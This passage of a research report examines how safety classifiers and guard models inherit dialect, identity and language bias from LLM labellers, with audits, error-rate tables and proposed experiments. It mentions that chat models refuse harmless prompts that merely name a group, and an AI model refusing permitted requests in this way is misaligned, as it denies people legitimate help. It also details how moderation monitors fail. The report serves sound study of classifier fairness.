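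Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran the most direct test of whether a classifier picks up dialect bias from an LLM labeller. They had LLMs, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the LLM labels for each dataset and tested them on tweets in AAE and SAE.

The classifiers assigned AAE tweets to categories such as hate, abuse and racism at a higher rate than SAE tweets. Differences in topic and swearing could explain that gap. The classifiers also had a higher false positive rate on AAE tweets, which is stronger evidence of bias because it counts only tweets with a harmless reference label. But harmless tweets may still contain more swear words in one dialect than in the other, so the higher rate doesn't show what triggers the errors.

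The measured gap may also be too small, because any harmless AAE tweets with a wrong "harmful" reference label drop out of the calculation.

A gap between dialects could come from the LLM's labels, the way the tweets were collected, or the pretrained model that the researchers turned into a classifier. *Offensive Content Detection in Online Social Platforms* (Okpala, 2024), a dissertation with an earlier version of the study, therefore included classifiers trained on human labels as a comparison. If the texts and the type of classifier are the same, any difference between classifiers trained on human labels and those trained on LLM labels must come from the labels or from chance.

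Such a comparison also has to account for how strict each labeller is. Suppose a classifier trained on human labels wrongly flags 20% of harmless AAE tweets and 10% of harmless SAE tweets, while one trained on an LLM's labels flags 45% and 30%. The ratio between the dialects falls from 2 to 1.5, but the gap grows from 10 to 15 percentage points. Both changes may have occurred just because the LLM was stricter with everyone. A fairer test would adjust the thresholds until both classifiers flag 10% of harmless SAE tweets, then compare their false positive rates on AAE.

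The same control would be even more useful for guard models. Developers often build these from LLMs that may already associate AAE with toxicity before safety training. A guard model's bias could therefore come from the labeller, from its own earlier training or from both. Researchers could separate these sources by training one copy of the base model on human labels and another on LLM labels for the same conversations.

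### Why did naming the dialect help people but not LLMs?

Sap and colleagues tested whether human raters would judge African American English (AAE) differently if they knew the dialect. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw an estimate of its dialect, and the third saw the tweet with an estimate of its author's race.

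When raters saw neither the dialect nor the writer's likely race, 42.5% of ratings said that an AAE tweet could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% when raters saw the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the likely race. Raters were less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally, and only the information about race clearly changed that share, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

Okpala and Cheng tried the same idea with LLMs, adding dialect to the labelling prompts. The 2024 dissertation describes this as a test of whether such priming reduces racial bias. The priming instead raised the rate at which AAE tweets were assigned to harmful categories.

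Sap and colleagues told their raters the name of the dialect and also that certain words, including the "-a" form of the n-word, "are considered harmless in African American English". This rule changed the right answer for many of the tweets. An LLM whose prompt only names the dialect has no such rule and must infer what the dialect implies.

The LLM's decision may depend on its associations with AAE. In Hofmann and colleagues' study of dialect prejudice, every model described AAE speakers in overwhelmingly negative terms, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. Naming the dialect might strengthen these associations, especially in a prompt that is already about hate.

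However, Live Science's *Common AI models believe racist stereotypes about African Americans* reports that the models in the same study used words such as "brilliant" when the researchers asked them directly about African Americans. If mentioning race explicitly brings out positive language, we might expect naming the dialect to make an LLM more lenient. The two findings are compatible if LLMs associate "African American English" more with bad grammar than with a group of people, but that explanation would need to be tested.

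People may also have had a motive that LLMs lack. About three quarters of Sap and colleagues' raters were White, and the researchers note that wanting not to seem prejudiced could have affected their answers. Developers also train LLMs to avoid prejudiced answers, but when an LLM labels hate speech, that training can lead it either to mark a Black speaker's slur as acceptable or to mark every slur as hateful.

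An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give an LLM the same tweets with four prompts: one that names the dialect, one that states which words are harmless, one that does both, and one that does neither. They could also label some SAE tweets as AAE. If the LLM flagged more of those tweets as well, the name of the dialect would be raising the scores regardless of the tweets' content.

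### Accuracy, stability and rare labels

Dialect bias is only one way in which LLM labels can damage a classifier. Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa, a small language model similar to BERT, on human labels and on labels from two sizes of the LLM Qwen2.5. They used four datasets and repeated each training run five times. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, the results were:

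| Source of the training labels | Average accuracy | Average F1 | Test texts with the same verdict in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.1% | 75.2 | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 86.9% | 65.2 | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 83.9% | 56.5 | 77.5% |

F1 here is averaged over the labels, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. It fell much further than accuracy, which suggests that the classifiers did worst on the rare labels. Lu and Smith confirmed this when they read through the errors, and found that the LLM had also done badly on those labels. They call these "minority classes", meaning uncommon labels, not minority groups of people.

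The data appear to be the 2017 tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, only about 6% of which are hate speech. If so, the worst affected label is hate speech, the one a moderator would care about most. The human labels used as the standard would also be correlated with dialect, so a classifier that departed from them could in principle have become fairer while scoring worse. Lu and Smith did not measure errors by dialect.

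The instability is a separate problem. With labels from the smaller Qwen model, more than half of the test texts got a different verdict in at least one of the five runs, although the researchers had not changed the task. One version of such a classifier might block a post that another would approve. A dialect gap found in one run could also be larger or absent in the next, so an auditor would need to train and test several copies.

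These LLMs were small, and the effect of their labels on accuracy varied widely by task. When the classifier only had to sort film reviews into positive and negative, using LLM labels instead of human ones lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On party manifestos labelled for political position, accuracy fell from 83.6% with human labels to 71.5% with labels from the larger Qwen model. A more capable labeller would probably do better on all four tasks, but on the hate speech data the larger Qwen model produced a worse classifier than the smaller one.

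Lu and Smith then looked for labels that changed when they gave the LLM different examples in its prompt, and replaced those with human labels. On the hate speech data, F1 recovered to 74.1, almost the level reached with human labels alone. The share of texts with a stable verdict did not improve. Replacing the 5% or 25% of labels with the lowest LLM confidence gave an F1 of only 61.4. An LLM's stated probabilities seem to be a weaker guide to its mistakes than whether its labels change with the examples in the prompt.

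A study of biased news reporting had a more favourable result. According to Kath and colleagues, Horych and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote of three LLMs to create 48,330 labels for media bias, far more than existing expert-labelled datasets contained. Classifiers trained only on the LLM labels performed nearly as well as those trained on expert labels, and sometimes better. They also scored 5% to 9% higher than the labelling LLMs on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy that accounts for true and false positives and true and false negatives.

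A classifier can outperform its labellers in this way if many of their errors are random, but it may still have learned their systematic errors. Detecting slant in news sentences is also a different task from detecting abuse in tweets.

The choice of labeller may explain some of the variation between studies. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three open LLMs, each with about 7 billion parameters, on labelling tweets. Zephyr labelled 72.9% of offensive tweets as harmless and only 3.1% of harmless tweets as offensive. In one test, Mistral labelled 60.4% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech.

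The study trained no classifiers, but we can predict how they would behave if each LLM's errors were spread evenly over the tweets. A classifier trained on Zephyr's labels would give offensive tweets a 27% probability of being offensive, so at the usual 50% threshold it would flag none of them. One trained on Mistral's labels would give harmless tweets a 60% probability of being hateful and flag them all. Lowering the threshold to about 15% would correct the Zephyr classifier, but only if the errors were spread evenly.

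### When an LLM writes the training text

Some developers ask LLMs to write training examples as well as label them, which can help when real examples are scarce. Kath and colleagues describe a 2022 project in which Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to produce 274,000 toxic and harmless statements, balanced across demographic groups. Models trained on these statements became much better at recognising abuse that contains no obvious insult. Balancing can also make a classifier less likely to treat the name of a group as a sign of harm. People still had to check samples of the text and correct some of the labels.

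In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on real data mixed with LLM-generated text, which made up 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the total. They mostly instructed the LLM to write biased text, so their experiment tests the effect of adding a known proportion of biased text, not the effect of biased labels on real text.

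To test for gender bias, the researchers had the model identify people's professions from short biographies. Adding biased text made it more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's, regardless of the amount or type of bias. The salaries it recommended rose for both sexes, but in most cases they rose more for men.

The results for culture were less uniform. With 10% or 20% biased text, the model generally improved at tasks that Li and colleagues considered only indirectly related to the bias, including hate speech detection. It got worse at directly related tasks, such as recognising misogyny and homophobia, even when little of the text was biased. The improvement may have come from the text being more varied, in which case adding varied text without the bias would have been safer. This is a problem for developers of safety classifiers, because a single overall score could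 rise while the detection of attacks on particular groups got worse.

Li and colleagues also repeated the training over several rounds, mixing real biographies with generated ones each time. The prompts in this test contained no gender cues and didn't ask for bias, which makes the test closer to ordinary practice than the rest of the study. Accuracy fell for all groups over the rounds. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, so the gap kept widening.

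A larger experiment with GPT-4o mini gave the opposite result for gender. After the team replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased ones, the model's recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men. Li and colleagues suggest that fairness training had already biased the model towards women and that the biased text strengthened this tendency, but they did not test this explanation. The contrast with Llama shows that the direction of an inherited bias depends on the model being trained as well as the training text.

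They tried three ways to reduce the effect:

- A warning at the start of each generated text, such as "The following text may contain bias". This worked better for gender than for culture, and better for classification than for writing.
- A placeholder in place of words that name a group, such as "Arabic". This helped most when only 5% of the text was biased.
- An extra term in the training loss that penalises the squared distance between the model's average internal representation of the real data and that of the generated data. This worked best on broad tasks such as classification, and with low doses of biased text.

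None of the three methods worked on every task, and some would transfer to LLM labels better than others. A placeholder can hide the name of a religion, but a dialect runs through the grammar and vocabulary of the whole text, so it can't be hidden this way. The extra loss term corrects for generated text that looks unlike real text. When an LLM labels real tweets, only the labels can be wrong, so the term would have much less to correct.

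## Are safety classifiers in use biased, and is the labelling to blame?

Audits of released safety classifiers have found more errors on text about some groups than about others, and larger differences between languages. These audits don't show that LLM labels are to blame, because auditors can usually see only a classifier's outputs, and few vendors disclose who or what labelled the training data.

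### Which harmless texts do classifiers flag?

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five services: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Google, Llama Guard 2, and Claude 3 Haiku with a moderation prompt published by Anthropic. The researchers used seven datasets, which held about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They tagged the texts with nine identity groups defined by gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. The tags record who a text is about, so the study measures bias by subject, not by the writer's dialect.

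Their measure, speech suppression, is a ratio:

speech suppression for a group = false positive rate on texts about the group / false positive rate on all texts.

If a service wrongly flags 10% of all harmless texts and 25% of the harmless texts about one group, the ratio for that group is 2.5. For services that return only scores, the researchers compared median scores on harmless texts instead. The table shows the group with the highest ratio for each service.

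| Service | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard 2 (flags) | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (flags) | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

A ratio means little without the overall rate. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless short texts and 3% of harmless longer ones. The ratio of 2.19 therefore means that it flagged about 44% of the harmless short texts about non-Christian religions, while the ratio of 5.05 means about 15% of the harmless longer texts about men. (The paper gives Claude's overall rate on short texts as 60%, which can't be right, because a ratio of 1.97 would then put the rate for White people above 100%.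 The 2024 version of *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* gives 30% for all texts together.)

The high ratios for men probably have more to do with the films' plots than with gender. The researchers found films about men partly through Wikipedia's lists of films about brothers, fathers, kings and princes. They also read 50 of the longer texts that OpenAI's service had wrongly flagged, and 29 involved violence. In a regression on all the texts, dominated by the short ones, the odds of a wrong flag rose more for texts about women than for texts about men. For Llama Guard 2, the odds roughly doubled for women and rose by about 40% for men.

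The result for religion is more consistent. With the other tags, length and type of text held constant, a text about a non-Christian religion had about 3 times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI, 4 times by Claude and 5 times by Llama Guard 2. For a text about Christianity, the odds were about a quarter higher with OpenAI and slightly lower with the other two.

The names of the religions don't seem to be the main trigger. One dataset consists of short phrases such as "hug" followed by a word for a group, and on these the ratio for non-Christian religions was below 1 for every service except Google's, which treated Christian and non-Christian terms alike. The gap on natural text must therefore come largely from the text around the religious terms. Some of the flags counted as false positives may also be correct. When the researchers read 50 of OpenAI's false positives among the short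 texts, they judged that 23 contained biased speech against a named group. If comments about Islam contain such speech more often, lenient reference labels would make the classifier look more biased than it is.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 by swapping words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority. Words for LGBT people raised the hate score at all five services. Words for women and Black people had small effects, and words for Latinos often lowered the score. Amazon's service also gave harmless sentences higher scores when they named Muslims or Jews. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

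These figures are for versions from 2024. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have since released newer models, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

### Do newer guards understand reclaimed slurs?

Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's newer moderation service on 300 posts containing a slur for Black people, gay people or women. The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance and Pattichis (2026), where at least five members of the relevant community judged each one. These judges considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed.

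WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and nearly every derogatory one. Llama Guard 3 flagged many reclaimed uses of the slurs for Black and gay people, and gave hate as the reason for both reclaimed and derogatory uses. Across these guards and the general LLMs in the same test, agreement with the community's majority verdict ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system had a negative kappa, meaning it agreed with the community less than chance would predict.

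The test was somewhat unfair to the guards. The annotators were asked to suppose that the writer belonged to the group, but the guards were given only the post. The same sentence can be friendly from one writer and hateful from another, so flagging it without information about the writer is sometimes defensible. WildGuard also had to treat each post as a request to a chatbot. Even so, a model that flags every post containing a slur does no better than a word list.

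Neither this audit nor the one by Proebsting and colleagues compared guard models on matched texts in AAE and SAE, so the training experiments in the last section remain the better evidence on dialect.

### Why is a low false positive rate not enough?

A classifier can avoid false positives by flagging almost nothing. Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements in which the hate is usually implied. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

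Looking only at wrong flags can also give a misleading picture of how well a classifier serves a single group. In Proebsting and colleagues' regression, harmless text about disability was slightly less likely than other text to be wrongly flagged by OpenAI's service or Llama Guard 2. But Hartmann and colleagues tested a set of services, including OpenAI's, and found that most of them frequently missed hate against disabled people.

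A low false negative rate can also mislead, because a classifier can achieve one by flagging nearly everything. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

The clearest demonstration comes from a comparison of eleven languages in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested five open systems: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, which was trained for 17 languages. They used public test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences implied hate without slurs or insults. Others were harmless but resembled hate, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it.

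| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Of the eleven groups, Hindi speakers had the fewest false positives from both guards, but the guards also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language, so the low false positive rate doesn't show that they treat Hindi speakers best. The keyword list is an extreme case. It flagged no Hindi sentences, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script and the test sentences are in Latin letters. PolyGuard had its highest rate of false positives and its second-highest rate of missed hate in Arabic, so Arabic speakers fare badly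 on both measures.

Measured error rates will vary between languages by chance, even if a classifier treats them equally. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless sentences in each of ten languages, and the auditor tests 100 sentences per language, the best and worst results will differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how large this gap would be if a system served all eleven languages equally. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in false positives was 11.2 points, about what chance would produce (11.6). The gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance, so an audit that measured only false positives would have missed this inequality.

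### Do more capable guards close the language gap?

Error rates depend on the threshold, so Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked the sentences. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect system scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. They compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators on the same sentences.

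In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system performed reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the human standard was low because the annotators had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

The larger Qwen3Guard model had an average AUC of 0.81 in nine languages, compared with 0.65 for the small one. But AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. The gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29, and for PolyGuard it was 0.33. Only the two Qwen3Guard models allow a comparison of size within one family, which is too few to establish a general rule.

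Two of the three researchers, Sabadin and Harding, founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third, Kingston, advises it. The paper argues that classifiers should classify messages by what they do, not by which words they contain. Tuteliq develops systems of that kind, so it would benefit if people accepted the argument. But the paper tests no Tuteliq product, and its results are easy to check because it uses public sentences and open models.

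The test also used the three guard models outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot, so their error rates on real traffic could be very different. Some languages may have had harder examples, because the sentences were not translations of one another. This difference is unlikely to explain the results for Arabic and Hindi, because the annotators scored 0.86 and 0.92 on those sentences.

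### What could cause the errors besides LLM labels?

Among the audited classifiers, WildGuard was trained mostly on GPT-4's labels, and Qwen3Guard on a mixture of human and model labels. Commercial vendors say less. Hartmann and colleagues found that four of the five they audited did not disclose even the type of model they used.

LLM labels are a plausible cause of some of these errors, since nearly all the models Törnberg tested rated AAE as more toxic. But the 2019 experiments showed that biased human labels can have the same effect.

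WildGuard's results show how hard it is to trace an error to a labeller. If WildGuard had learned from GPT-4 to flag every reclaimed slur, we would expect GPT-4 to flag them all too. In Chance and Chang's test, a later model, GPT-4o, had the highest F1 of the general LLMs at recognising reclaimed uses. This suggests that WildGuard learned to flag them from another source, but GPT-4o had an advantage because its prompt asked directly whether the use was reclaimed, whereas WildGuard judged only whether the text was a harmful request. GPT-4 could have labelled slurs much more harshly under a prompt about harm.

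Even when every label is correct, a classifier can learn a bias from the mix of texts in its training data. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups in a hate speech dataset were labelled as hate. A classifier trained on that dataset could learn that the words predict hate. OpenAI tried to prevent this by adding template sentences to its training data. When Proebsting and colleagues audited OpenAI's service on similar templates, it had almost no false positives for seven of the nine groups, the exceptions being LGBT and straight people. If the mix is the cause, adding correctly labelled harmless texts about a group should reduce the errors, whoever supplies the labels.

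A safety classifier may also inherit biases from the LLM it was built from. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the names of groups alone could lead chat models to refuse harmless prompts, and a classifier built from such a model might inherit this tendency. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports results for Qwen suggesting that differences in how chat models treat dialects come from particular training methods and are not inherent to LLMs. Two classifiers trained on identical labels could therefore have different biases if they were built from different LLMs.

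Chance and Chang compared guard models with the LLMs they were built on. Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 had almost the same F1 on reclaimed slurs, which is consistent with the guard inheriting a weakness from its base model. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, so guard training can also help. These comparisons are only suggestive, because two models can have the same F1 while making different errors, and the guards and the LLMs answered different questions.

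Sabadin and colleagues note that multilingual guards rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. These translations may contain insults that nobody uses. Machine translation also normally writes Hindi in Devanagari, which could explain why the guards handled Hindi so badly in Latin letters, but not why they were weak in Arabic. Another possible cause is the base model, since both Qwen3Guard and the tested version of PolyGuard derive from Qwen models. The toxicity classifier, which has a different base, missed only 18.6% of the hate in Hindi, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless sentences.

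The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A threshold of 0.5 in every language will therefore flag many more harmless sentences in Portuguese, even though the classifier ranks sentences slightly better there than in French. Hartmann and colleagues also saw signs of badly placed thresholds. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but was right only 61.6% of the time. A different threshold can't fix the guards' results in Arabic and Hindi, where an AUC near 0.5 means that hateful and harmless sentences have nearly the same spread of scores.

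### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could extend the comparison suggested in the last section, in which two copies of one base model learn from human and LLM labels for the same texts. The texts should include enough AAE and SAE, and the people and the LLM should follow the same written policy. Repeating the training with a second base model would show how much of any gap comes from the base. Suppose the false positive rate on AAE exceeded the rate on SAE by these amounts, in percentage points:

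| Base model | Trained on human labels | Trained on LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 7 |

Switching from human to LLM labels adds 5 points with either base model, and using A instead of B adds 4 points with either set of labels. The 2 points that remain with base B and human labels could come from the mix of texts, bias in the human labels, or base B itself. If the LLM labels added 5 points with A and nothing with B, the labels would be harmful only with certain base models.

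The researchers could test whether the LLM is simply stricter than the people by training a third copy on the human labels, after changing randomly chosen "safe" labels to "harmful" until the share of harmful labels matched the LLM's. If this copy had as large a dialect gap as the one trained on LLM labels, strictness would be enough to explain the gap. If its gap were smaller, the LLM's choice of which texts to mark as harmful must also matter. For a multilingual guard, they could train another copy on texts written by native speakers instead of machine translations.

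The people who label the test set should be fluent in the dialect and should not see either set of training labels. The researchers would also need to train each copy several times, given the instability that Lu and Smith found.

The test set has to be fairly large. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that it takes about 800 texts per language or dialect to detect one with an error rate of 15% when the usual rate is 10%. Showing that one classifier has a wider gap than another would probably take more, because both gaps are uncertain, though running the classifiers on the same texts would reduce the number.

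Only the vendors can run this experiment on the private data behind commercial classifiers, but outside researchers could run it on WildGuardTrain, which is public and already has GPT-4's labels. Rao and colleagues paid people roughly $2 per item judged. At that rate, human labels for 10,000 WildGuardTrain items would cost about $20,000, plus the cost of collecting and labelling more texts in AAE.

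## What reduces inherited bias, and what does each remedy miss?

Developers can try to reduce inherited bias at every stage, from choosing the labeller to setting the classifier's threshold. Most remedies work best on random errors or on texts that name a group with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Researchers have rarely tried them on dialect, where the evidence of harsher labels is strongest.

### Testing the judge first

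Developers usually check a judge by comparing its labels with people's on a small sample. Törnberg argues that such a sample is unlikely to reveal racial bias, and that models' explanations of their labels rarely mention it. Enough matched pairs can reveal it. In the earlier example, a judge marked only the AAE version harmful in 12% of pairs and only the SAE version in 3%. A developer needs about 140 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that gap, according to a standard power calculation.

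*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from the research organisation RAND that automates similar checks. An LLM rewrites a set of replies, and people can accept, edit or reject each rewrite. Some rewrites should reverse the label, while others change only the spacing, wording or length and should leave it unchanged. The software also repeats identical items.

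Four judges gave the expected label for HarmBench items only 68% of the time when the software repeated the items unchanged, and 50% to 62% of the time after changes to spacing and indentation. The layout changes therefore explain only a small part of the unexpected labels. The study used just 10 to 16 items per benchmark, so a single item could move a score by several points.

The software has no test for names or dialect. A developer could add one, since the software already paraphrases replies, but speakers of the dialect would have to check the results. In one of RAND's tests, which altered records of AI agents at work, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records.

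*AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether an LLM could stand in for a human annotator, and the test can be repeated within each demographic group. On DICES-350, four LLMs passed against all the raters together, but only one passed in all 13 groups. Two of the others failed only among Latino raters, and the third failed among Latino raters and in two other groups. All of these failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on each LLM makes a chance failure more likely.

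A better prompt can remove some errors before labelling starts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten LLM judges rate the toxicity of 521 sentences and compared their ratings with those of 15 people per sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average ratings were off by 0.21 points with a minimal prompt and 0.12 with detailed instructions and examples. Asking for ratings from −3 to 3 made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points on average. The study didn't compare groups of writers, so it shows how to correct a judge's general strictness but not its bias against particular groups. Rewriting the policy is less dependable, because judges tend to keep to the standard they learned in training.

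### What does a jury add?

A jury labels each text by the majority vote of several models. The earlier example had three models, each wrong on 20% of texts. Their majority is wrong when at least two of them err, so with independent errors its exact error rate is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%.

If the three labelers make all the same errors, the majority is still wrong on 20% of texts. If they always give the same label on 60% of texts and label the rest independently, their errors have a correlation of 0.6 and the majority is wrong about 16% of the time.

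Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.60 among judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The judges had to pick the better of two replies in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The researchers convert the average correlation ρ among *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Here are their results for four juries:

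| Jury | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| Small open models | 5 | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| All of these | 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The jury of 11 was about as accurate as a typical member of the first jury working alone. With 300 pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The study also counted tied votes as wrong, which can lower a jury's score. Some of the correlation may also come from wrong reference labels, because every judge that decides such a pair correctly counts as making the same error.

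Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the two contradict each other. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the panel's accuracy of 72.0% barely exceeded the best member's 71.8%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families was not enough to make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

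Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested how well juries of models judge harm. Their three juries agreed with people 70% to 71% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single judge. One jury included two judges with opposite biases, one favouring the first reply and the other the second. This jury was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected its judgments.

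Balancing a jury in this way requires judges that lean in opposite directions, and 18 of Törnberg's 19 models rated AAE as more toxic. Majority voting would leave a gap between the dialects even if the judges' errors were independent. Suppose three such judges each wrongly flag 20% of harmless AAE posts and 2% of harmless SAE posts. The majority then wrongly flags 10.4% of the AAE posts and 0.12% of the SAE posts. The gap falls from 18 percentage points to about 10, but a harmless AAE post is now almost 90 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless SAE post, up from 10 times. If each judge instead wrongly flagged 60% of some kind of text, the majority would wrongly flag 65% of it.

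### Which texts should people label?

Developers can save money by asking people to label only the texts on which a jury of models disagrees. In Kohli's main experiment, the nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and their majority was wrong on 37% of those. Reviewing all 681 would find about 250 of the jury's 280 errors, but people would have to read two thirds of the data. The remaining 29 errors were among the 319 unanimous verdicts. These matter most to a developer worried about systematic bias, because all nine models share them.

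A single judge's uncertainty is no better at revealing shared errors, since a judge can give a biased label confidently every time. Selecting texts for human review by dialect is more direct. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the judge marked 36 AAE posts harmful, of which 16 were harmless. If people checked those 36 posts and judged them correctly, they would fix 16 of the judge's 30 errors.

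This requires the developer to find the AAE posts, and automatic dialect detectors make many mistakes. Reviewers who don't recognise the dialect may also repeat the judge's errors, since Sap and colleagues' raters were less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive when they knew its dialect. Naming the dialect in an LLM's prompt had the opposite effect. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that asking instruction-tuned judges to answer as members of a group had little effect on average.

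### What rule is each annotator following?

When annotators disagree, the developer needs to know whether someone misread the task, the policy was unclear, or the annotators have different views of harm. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) infer each annotator's implicit policy from the labels alone.

GPT-4o first listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in a safety dataset, which were then merged into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An automatic method marked which concepts each text contained. Finally, a simple model learned which concepts, or combinations of them, led a particular annotator to label a text unsafe. The model treats a text as safe unless it contains one of those concepts or combinations.

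These simple models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the labels that five LLMs gave to new texts. In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered both rules.

The method, applied to the human ratings in DICES, suggested that some raters had misread the task and judged the whole conversation, including the user's harmful remarks, instead of only the chatbot's reply. Others marked a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful remark, a case that the policy didn't clearly cover. Some ratings also differed by age. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on, millennials called the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Better instructions could correct the raters who misread the task, but the policy's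 author has to choose between the two reasonable views of the flat-Earth reply.

A developer could fit the same kind of model to an LLM's labels and to people's labels, then compare the rules. This would probably miss dialect bias, because the concepts describe what a text mentions, not its grammar. For example, no concept in the list represents a labeller's reaction to double negatives.

Oesterling and colleagues also suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that the combined model flags any text that at least one group considers harmful. Because each rule can only make a text look less safe, this would help readers whose objections a majority vote ignores, but not speakers of African American English (AAE) whose harmless posts the classifier already flags.

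### Can a human sample correct the labels?

Social scientists use LLM labels to compare groups of texts, and statisticians have developed ways to correct such comparisons with a small human-labelled sample. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested these corrections on 37 labelling tasks. They had 18 LLMs label the texts and checked whether 2,361 statistical comparisons led to the same conclusions as they did with human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

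The researchers then tried 21 ways of using a human sample. When they replaced some of the LLM labels with human ones, 30% to 38% of comparisons with no real difference appeared to show one, compared with the 5% expected of a sound test. A correction called confidence-driven inference achieved about 5% with only 100 human labels. However, corrections of this kind missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no LLM labels gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%. Having people label texts the LLM was likely to get wrong, rather than random texts, made little difference.

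In its simplest form, such a correction works like this:

corrected share = share the LLM flags + average of (human label − LLM label) in the sample.

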